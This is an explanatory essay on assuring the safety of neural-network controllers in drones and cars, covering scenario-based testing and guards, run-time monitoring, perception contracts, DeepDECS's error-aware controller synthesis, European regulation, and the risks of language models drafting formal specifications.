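Much of the industry's work called "scenario-based" is testing, in which a scenario is a situation to simulate. TU Clausthal's *Scenario-based Safefty Assurance for AI-based Aviation Systems* describes this as an alternative to measuring tests by distance driven. Engineers leave out uneventful stretches, such as long straight roads, and collect the situations worth checking. An expert describes each situation in plain language, and a tool turns the description into simulator instructions. The research group says the method is common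 for cars and increasingly used in aviation.

In *AutonomyLens* (2026), the description of a drone test covers the mission, the terrain, the wind, the quality of satellite navigation, the people and vehicles nearby, and added difficulties such as gusts or trees that hide a target. A language model can draft these descriptions, but people review them. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, generates situations from a map, the manoeuvre of the car under test, and the manoeuvres and positions of other road users.

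Engineers can combine such tests with scenario-based programming by running a guarded controller through a set of traffic situations and recording which guards intervene. These records can reveal a bad rule or a weak network.

### A possible pipeline for a delivery drone

The table combines separate studies into a sequence of five stages, which no one has published or tested as a whole. Its example is a rule that a delivery drone may descend only above its delivery point or its base.

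| Stage | What the engineers would do | Closest published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Write scenarios | Block DESCEND elsewhere, and check all the rules for deadlock | A quadrotor program in simulation, and model checking of small programs |
| Train | Count violations of the rule and limit them | Turtlebot3, in simulation and on the physical robot |
| Verify | Search for readings elsewhere that make the network choose DESCEND | Turtlebot3 networks, ACAS Xu, and a simulated landing |
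| Guard | Keep the block in place during flight | Scenario guards on Turtlebot3 agents, and SOTER's switching on a real drone |
| Monitor | Check that sensors, wind and computing delays stay within the limits assumed | Drona and SOTER, for a patrol drone |

Each stage therefore has some evidence, but only the last two have evidence from a drone, and that drone's supervisor was not a scenario program. The connections between stages have the least evidence.

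The rules may conflict. SOTER's battery module lands the drone when its charge runs low, but the example rule blocks DESCEND unless the drone is over its base or delivery point. If the charge ran low anywhere else, the drone would hover until its battery was empty. The engineers would need an exception for emergencies, and then another rule about where the drone may land in one. Desai and colleagues recognise a similar problem in SOTER, where one module's switch may require another to switch too, and leave it to future work.

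Scenarios are also harder to apply to a drone's actions than to the Turtlebot3's. The Turtlebot3 chooses among three named moves, while a drone's steering controller may output four continuous thrusts, none of which corresponds to DESCEND by itself. The simplest arrangement would apply scenarios to a network that chooses manoeuvres and leave the thrusts to a conventional controller with its own proof. The spacecraft docking study verified a network that sets thrusts directly, but it covered only one simplified craft and used no guards.

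Engineers who retrain the network have to verify it again, but the scenarios and a SOTER-style supervisor would carry over unchanged. For a drone whose network changes often, this is a strong reason to rely on the guard and the supervisor for safety and to use verification mainly to choose between networks.

### What European rules ask of learned components

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 leaves aircraft and type-approved road vehicles largely to their own laws. The European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

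In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper setting out what it expects from developers of machine-learning components. They should define the conditions in which the component will operate, show that the training data cover those conditions, verify the trained model, give users suitable explanations and reduce the risk that remains. The paper covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. It leaves reinforcement learning and more independent systems for later, so the delivery drone would fall outside it on both counts. In November 2025 EASA began consulting on its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

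For cars, a 2022 EU regulation governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. The manufacturer must show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk and must report safety problems that arise after approval. Authorities audit how the manufacturer manages safety and test the vehicle in a range of traffic situations. A proof about a network, or a record of what its guards prevented, could support the manufacturer's case, but approval covers the whole driving system.

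## Why is it hard to specify what a learned controller should do?

A verifier needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to check. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry argue in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that learned components make all three harder to supply. Engineers can read a network's weights from a file, but they have to write the property and the environment model themselves. If they make a mistake in either, a valid proof may not establish what they intended.

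### A pedestrian has no definition in pixels

The rule "do not drive forward when a pedestrian is ahead" is hard to specify for a controller that relies on a camera. A guard scenario can block FORWARD, but only if a program can evaluate the guard's condition. A laser scanner returns a distance, which engineers can compare with a threshold. A camera returns a grid of pixel values, and nobody knows a formula over those values that identifies the images containing a pedestrian, who may be crouching, wearing a dark coat or half hidden by a van. Engineers use a network to recognise pedestrians because they don't have such a formula.

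In practice, the guard would rely on a perception network. Engineers could then prove that the vehicle never drives forward when that network reports a pedestrian, but they could not use the same method to rule out driving forward when the network misses one.

Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the whole vehicle instead of the component. For example, a car could be required to keep a minimum distance from every object while it moves, a rule that can be written without referring to pixels or pedestrians. This works well when the car should treat all objects the same way. But a car that kept two metres from everything could not pass parked cars in a narrow street, and it would brake for a drifting plastic bag. If the distance depends on the kind of object, the specification has to include those categories again.

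The proof also still needs some link between the world and the network's estimate of it. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, a 2025 survey, describes perception contracts, which state how far the estimate may be from the truth. If *s* is the true distance from the centre of a car to the centre of its lane, and *ŝ* is the network's estimate, a simple contract is

$$|s - \hat{s}| \le r$$

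Suppose the lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 1.8 metres, so the car can drift 0.85 metres either way before it leaves the lane. If the controller keeps *ŝ* within 0.5 metres of the centre and *r* is 0.3, then

$$|s| \le |\hat{s}| + |s - \hat{s}| \le 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8$$

and the car stays in its lane. A contract can also allow different errors in different places, such as a larger one on a straight road than in a bend.

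Engineers can prove the second half of this argument, that the car is safe if the contract holds, with methods that predate neural networks. They cannot prove the first half, that the contract holds, with a network verifier, because the true position is not one of the network's inputs. Instead, they have to compare the network's estimates with known positions, which is easy in a simulator and more expensive on a road. Even if the contract held on 10,000 independent test images, the network could still break it on about 0.03% of images, or one bad estimate every five or six minutes at ten images a second.

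The survey describes how researchers used contracts to find conditions in which an automated landing is safe. They started with a wide range of lighting conditions and sun angles, then narrowed it until the contract fit the data and was strong enough to prove safety. Knowing these conditions is more useful than a single verdict that the system is safe or unsafe. However, an aircraft in flight cannot check the contract directly because it has no access to its true position.

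Another approach is to model the images. The landing study with a hand-built camera network used geometry to do this. For aircraft taxiing, other researchers trained a generator network to produce a plausible image for each position and joined it to the controller. Their guarantee covers only the images the generator can produce, so they also measured how much of the range of plausible images it captured.

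### Building the error rate into the controller

Engineers can also accept that the perception network will sometimes be wrong and design the controller around its error rate. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this called DeepDECS. In its running example, a robot travels between waypoints while another agent moves nearby. A network predicts whether the two are on a collision course, and the controller decides whether to go on or wait. The robot must finish its journey without a collision at least 90% of the time, and should do so quickly.

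DeepDECS uses additional checks to sort predictions into more and less trustworthy groups. One check is whether the network's confidence, after a correction for overconfidence, is at least 0.8. Another is whether small changes in the inputs would change the answer. Calinescu and colleagues call these verification techniques, but neither proves that a prediction is right, because a network can give a wrong answer with high confidence and keep giving it when the inputs change slightly.

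They tested the network on 49,000 examples and used the confidence check to divide the results:

| Prediction | Confidence at least 0.8 | On a collision course | Not on a collision course | Predictions that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | Yes | 2,302 | 1,266 | 35% |
| Collision | No | 2,786 | 8,447 | 75% |
| Clear | Yes | 180 | 25,095 | 0.7% |
| Clear | No | 353 | 8,571 | 4.0% |

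The method turns these counts into probabilities. If *C_v*[*k*, *k*′] is the number of examples of true class *k* that the network put in class *k*′ with check result *v*, then

$$p_{kk'v} = \frac{C_v[k, k']}{\text{number of examples of class } k}$$

DeepDECS adds these probabilities to a robot model that originally assumed perfect perception. It then searches for controllers that meet the 90% requirement and offer the best trade-offs between safety and time. The printed example divides by a smaller total than the formula does, so the calculations below follow the formula.

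In the robot's model, another agent is nearby 80% of the time, and is on a collision course in a quarter of those cases. Three simple controllers would then perform as follows:

| When the robot waits | Collisions | Average number of waits |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 20% | 0 |
| When the network predicts a collision | 2.8% | 0.46 |
| Also when it predicts "clear" with low confidence | 1.2% | 0.81 |

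The confidence check more than halves the collisions but increases waiting time. Both of the last two controllers meet the requirement, so the choice depends on how the operator values time against damage. Calinescu and colleagues assume that collisions in this example are not catastrophic. The same calculation for a car and a pedestrian would need a far stricter limit.

They also prove that if no controller meets the requirements with perfect perception, none will meet them when a network handles perception. Engineers can therefore find out early that the requirements or the vehicle must change.

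The model treats each retry as independent of the last, which probably makes waiting look more effective than it is, because a network that misreads an approaching agent may well misread it again a moment later. The figures also depend on how common collision courses are. They made up 11% of the test examples but 25% of the situations in the robot's model. Using the higher figure raises the chance that a low-confidence "clear" is wrong from 4.0% to 9.6%, even though the network is the same.

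### What the proof assumes about everything else

In older applications of formal verification, such as device drivers, engineers could use an environment model that allowed almost any behaviour and still prove something useful. This doesn't work for city traffic. Seshia and colleagues point out that it may be impossible even to list the relevant variables, and that a very permissive model produces too many false alarms. For example, it would include an oncoming car that swerves across the road at the last moment, which no controller could avoid. To prove anything, engineers have to assume that such behaviour won't happen, and those assumptions may be false in the real world.

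People are particularly hard to model. Engineers can learn a model of human drivers from recorded behaviour, as Seshia and colleagues did in earlier work with people in driving simulators. The model's accuracy depends on the data and on which features of driving the designers chose to include. Seshia and colleagues therefore want the model to represent its own uncertainty, so that the proof accounts for it.

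Their main proposal is to make the assumptions explicit and check them while the vehicle operates. Engineers look for conditions *A* that are sufficient for the safety property and that the vehicle's sensors can monitor. Ideally, they would use the weakest sufficient conditions, because weaker assumptions let the vehicle operate in more places. But the weakest conditions may involve things the vehicle cannot measure, such as another driver's intentions, so engineers may have to use stronger ones.

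Monitoring works best for conditions that change slowly. A drone that is safe in winds up to 10 metres per second can estimate the wind in flight and land when it reaches 8. Monitoring works poorly for assumptions about what others are about to do. In the earlier car-following example, we calculated the safe gap of 40.4 metres by assuming that the front car brakes at no more than 8 metres per second squared. If the front car hits something and slows at 12 instead, the safe gap is 48.7 metres. A rear car following at 40.4 metres can detect the broken assumption immediately, but it is already 8.3 metres too close and will crash unless it can brake harder than we assumed.

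A useful monitor must therefore warn in advance. The 2025 survey describes a method for learning such a monitor from simulated situations. The monitor uses only variables that the vehicle can measure, and predicts whether the vehicle is about to leave the conditions it was designed for. Researchers have demonstrated the method on driving systems and on automated aircraft taxiing and landing.

Scenarios are a natural way to act on such a warning. One could wait for an event such as WIND_LIMIT_NEAR and then block every action except those that lead to a landing. However, the fallback also depends on assumptions. Landing is safe only if the ground below is clear, and stopping a car when its sensors fail is safe only if the traffic behind it stops too.

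### Discrete events and continuous commands

Scenarios describe discrete events, but a vehicle's behavior involves continuous quantities such as steering angle, speed and time. Engineers can lose important information when they translate one into the other.

Yerushalmi and colleagues gave their congestion-control scenario three events, for raising, lowering and keeping the sending rate, so the rule against three increases in a row treats all increases alike. Three increases of 1% break the rule although they raise the rate by only about 3%, while two increases of 50% are allowed and more than double it. If the aim is to leave room for other senders, a limit on the total increase over a period would fit better than a limit on the number of increases.

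The rule also counts decisions rather than seconds, so the length of time it covers depends on how often the controller decides. Three decisions take 0.3 seconds for a controller that decides ten times a second, but 0.06 seconds if engineers upgrade the computer and it decides 50 times a second.

Events that carry numbers solve part of the problem. A scenario can block every acceleration above a given value, or add up rate increases and compare the total with a limit. Engineers still have to choose these limits, and they need a solver fast enough for the vehicle.

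A block also cannot show how bad a violation is. Corsi and colleagues used all-or-nothing costs in training, so under a rule to stay two metres from people, passing someone at 1.9 metres and hitting them would each count as one violation.

Seshia and colleagues trace this to a mismatch between two traditions. Formal methods usually state requirements that are true or false, while machine learning uses rewards and costs that vary by degree. They recommend logics that give each run a number. For the rule "always stay at least two metres away", where *d*(*t*) is the distance at time *t*, the number is the smallest margin during the run:

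$$\rho = \min_t \,\big(d(t) - 2\big)$$

A positive ρ means the vehicle obeyed the rule with a margin. The pass at 1.9 metres has a ρ of −0.1 and the hit has a ρ of −2, so a training algorithm or a test tool can rank the hit as worse.

This is an improvement, but it requires new choices. Such logics usually combine two rules by taking the smaller of their margins. If one margin is in metres and the other in metres per second, engineers have to decide how to compare them. The minimum also doesn't account for duration, so a car that is 10 centimetres too close for an instant scores the same as one that stays there for an hour. Engineers can define a measure that includes duration, but they still have to decide how much weight to give it.

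### Failures that nobody has seen

Corsi and colleagues wrote their three rules to stop odd turns they had already seen, and DeepRM's developers corrected faults as they found them. Fixing observed faults is a sensible way to improve a product, but it does not protect against failures that have not yet occurred.

For the Turtlebot3, such a list can leave out the case of a thin obstacle between two distance readings. The robot's seven readings are 30° apart. If each comes from a single narrow beam, neighbouring beams are about half a metre apart at a range of one metre, and a chair leg can stand between them. None of the three rules covers this case. An engineer who thought of it could not write a guard for it, because the leg does not appear in the inputs.

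A rule about an outcome, such as "never touch anything", covers more than a rule about a cause, such as "never turn left and then right", which rules out only one habit. The outcome rule applies even to obstacles the engineers forgot, such as chair legs and glass doors. However, engineers can only check it with a model of the vehicle and its surroundings, and if the model omits chair legs, the proof does not cover them.

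With such a model, a tool can work out the detailed rules. The 2025 survey describes a method that starts from a system-level property, such as an aircraft staying on the taxiway, and assumes the perception network may return any estimate. It then computes the weakest assumption about the network's outputs that guarantees the aircraft stays on the taxiway. Engineers can use the result as a requirement for training or as a run-time monitor. They do not have to think of each failure themselves, because the method derives the dangerous sequences of estimates from the property.

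Automated search can also reveal failures before they happen on the road. The survey covers tools that search for simulated situations in which the whole system violates a stated property, and reports that they work on driving systems whose networks have hundreds of millions of parameters. The search can handle far larger systems than formal verification because it doesn't need a proof. But it finds only violations of properties that someone wrote down.

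Seshia and colleagues also suggest inferring likely properties of the learned component from its recorded behaviour. These properties can help testers notice when something has changed, but they are risky as safety requirements. If a controller always passes cyclists too closely, the properties inferred from it would include close passing as normal behaviour.

### Rules that conflict, and rules that should give way

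The number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the number of rules. Three rules form three pairs, while fifty form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, any of which might conflict in some situation. The training experiments with scenarios used at most three rules. Corsi and colleagues say their results show that the method scales, but they also list scalability among the questions that need more work. The second assessment is fairer, since a real vehicle would need many more than three rules.

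A model checker can find conflicts that block every action, but it will not report a deadlock when the rules leave one bad action available. For example, the Turtlebot3's turning rules can permit only FORWARD when there is a wall ahead. To catch this, engineers need another property requiring the remaining action to be acceptable.

A rule that is usually good can also forbid the right action in an emergency. Suppose a scenario blocks a car from crossing a solid line, and a lorry has broken down in the lane ahead. An engineer adds a scenario that requests CROSS_LINE when the lane is obstructed and the other side is clear. The new scenario has no effect because the existing block overrides its request, so the engineer has to edit the original scenario.

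This limits one of the method's main attractions, because engineers can add a prohibition without reading the existing rules but cannot add an exception that way. The modifier scenarios proposed by Ashrov and Katz could return a blocked event, but only if the designers give up the guarantee that blocks are final. A safer design would build a release into each prohibition. The line scenario could stop blocking when it receives RELEASE_LINE, and other scenarios could request or block that event. Engineers could then add exceptions, and limits on the exceptions, without changing the original code.

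When every available action breaks some rule, the controller needs to know which rule matters more. Engineers could rank the rules and have the controller choose the action that breaks the least important one. If a child runs into the road, the car would cross into an empty lane rather than hit the child. But a strict ranking gives bad results when the rules involve risk. Any movement carries some chance of a collision, so a controller that always put minimizing that chance ahead of lower-ranked rules would never move the car.

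The usual remedy is to set an acceptable level of risk and pursue the other goals within it, as DeepDECS does with its 90% requirement. This makes the specification workable, but someone has to choose that level. The owner of a warehouse robot can make that choice, but for a car on a public road it also affects people who never agreed to it.

### How naturally do people write scenarios?

One argument for scenarios is that people find them natural, so a driving instructor or a pilot could write the rules or at least check them. Researchers have studied this claim with students and children, on tasks much simpler than controlling a vehicle.

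*Spaghetti for the main course* (Gordon, Marron and Meerbaum-Salant, 2012) examines programs that children wrote in Scratch, a visual programming environment. The children had no other training, and nobody had told them to write scenarios. Earlier research had identified recurring patterns in their programs, which the paper connects with scenario-based programming. This suggests that beginners may divide programs into separate pieces of behaviour on their own, but it does not show that the pieces work correctly together.

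In *Scenario-Based Programming* (2014), Alexandron, Armoni and colleagues studied nine graduate students in computer science and 19 high-school students aged 17 and 18. The graduate students built projects in live sequence charts, the original diagram language for scenarios, and in Statecharts, which describe each object's behaviour separately. The high-school students used only live sequence charts and had already taken two courses that taught Java. The researchers interviewed all nine graduate students and four of the high-school students, and examined projects, class notes and exam answers.

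They concluded that students thought at a higher level when using scenarios. The students concentrated on what the system should do and could capture a task in one chart instead of dividing it among objects. One high-school student could explain a chart that a teammate had written. A graduate recalled four or five design meetings for the Statecharts project, whereas the scenario project "just flowed". The graduate also said the Statecharts project was harder partly because it came first, so practice may explain some of the difference.

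Another finding, more important for safety, is that the students usually wrote a new scenario without considering how it would interact with the old ones, then ran the program to see what happened. Some could not predict how the system they had built would behave. Alexandron and colleagues treat this mainly as a benefit, because the execution mechanism does work that programmers would otherwise do in their heads. It probably is a benefit in a classroom project. But the dangerous faults in a vehicle often lie in the interactions between scenarios, and a programmer who does not anticipate them depends completely on testing and model checking to find them.

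The study is small, and its interviews rely on memory because they took place after the event. David Harel, who helped invent the language, taught the graduate course and was one of the researchers. The researchers did not count errors or measure how long the work took, so the study supports a claim about how students think but doesn't show that scenarios lead to fewer mistakes.

Experienced programmers may also find scenarios less natural than beginners do. In *The Effect of Previous Programming Experience on the Learning of Scenario-Based Programming*, Alexandron, Armoni and colleagues report that experience led programmers to misunderstand new concepts, and sometimes to distort them to keep using familiar patterns. The engineers who build vehicle software are experienced programmers, so they may need extra training in scenarios.

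### Rules drafted by language models

If the notation is an obstacle, people could describe the rules in ordinary language and let software translate them. Gordon and Harel pursued this idea before modern language models in *Steps towards Scenario-Based Programming with a Natural Language Interface*, hoping to open programming to many more people. In 2024 Harel, Katz, Marron and Szekely proposed using chatbots to draft scenario models, which people and automated tools would inspect. The 2025 work on integrating large language models with scenario-based programming continues in this direction.

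A translator has to resolve ambiguities that the speaker may not notice. Consider the instruction "after a left turn, do not turn right until you have moved forward". In temporal logic, this could become any of the following:

$$\begin{aligned} A:&\quad \square\big(\text{LEFT} \to \bigcirc(\neg\text{RIGHT} \;\mathcal{W}\; \text{FORWARD})\big) \\ B:&\quad \square\big(\text{LEFT} \to \bigcirc(\neg\text{RIGHT} \;\mathcal{U}\; \text{FORWARD})\big) \\ C:&\quad \square\big(\text{LEFT} \to \bigcirc\neg\text{RIGHT}\big) \end{aligned}$$

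Formula A forbids right turns until the robot moves forward, but doesn't require it to ever move forward. Formula B also requires it to move forward eventually. Formula C forbids a right turn only at the next step.

| Run | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEFT, FORWARD, RIGHT, then FORWARD forever | Obeys | Obeys | Obeys |
| LEFT, STOP, RIGHT, then FORWARD forever | Breaks | Breaks | Obeys |
| LEFT, then STOP forever | Obeys | Breaks | Obeys |

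On a robot whose only actions are FORWARD, LEFT and RIGHT, formulas A and C allow the same runs. If an engineer adds STOP, they no longer do. A draft formula that passes every test on one robot can therefore be wrong for another.

A verifier cannot determine which of the three the speaker meant, because it checks the network against a formula and does not take the English instruction as input. If a drafting tool returns C when the speaker meant A, the verifier may produce a correct proof that the network satisfies C. This makes drafting a specification riskier than drafting a proof. A solver can reject a bad safety certificate proposed by a language model because the requirement is already fixed, but a requirement proposed by the model can only be checked against what someone intended.

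People also make this kind of mistake. The caption for Corsi and colleagues' code for the back-and-forth rule names the wrong turn. A language model that accurately translated the caption into code would produce a rule that forbids the robot to continue a turn and permits it to reverse one. The code would still run, and a verifier could still check a network against it.

Reported accuracy figures for tools that draft formal specifications depend on what the evaluators counted as correct. A draft that a program can parse may still differ in meaning from the original instruction. A better test is whether the draft is logically equivalent to an expert's formula, although the expert may also have misread the instruction. Small error rates also add up. If a tool got each rule right 95% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get every rule in a 50-rule specification right only about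 8% of the time. At 99% per rule, that would rise to about 61%.

Automated checks can still remove many bad drafts. A model checker can find rules that deadlock and rules whose starting condition never occurs. To check whether a draft matches what the person meant, a tool could generate several drafts of the same instruction, search for a short run that some drafts allow and others forbid, and ask the person whether that run is acceptable. Someone who cannot read formula B can easily say whether a robot may turn left and then stand still forever. Each answer rules out some drafts, but if every draft contains the same misunderstanding, comparing them won't reveal it.
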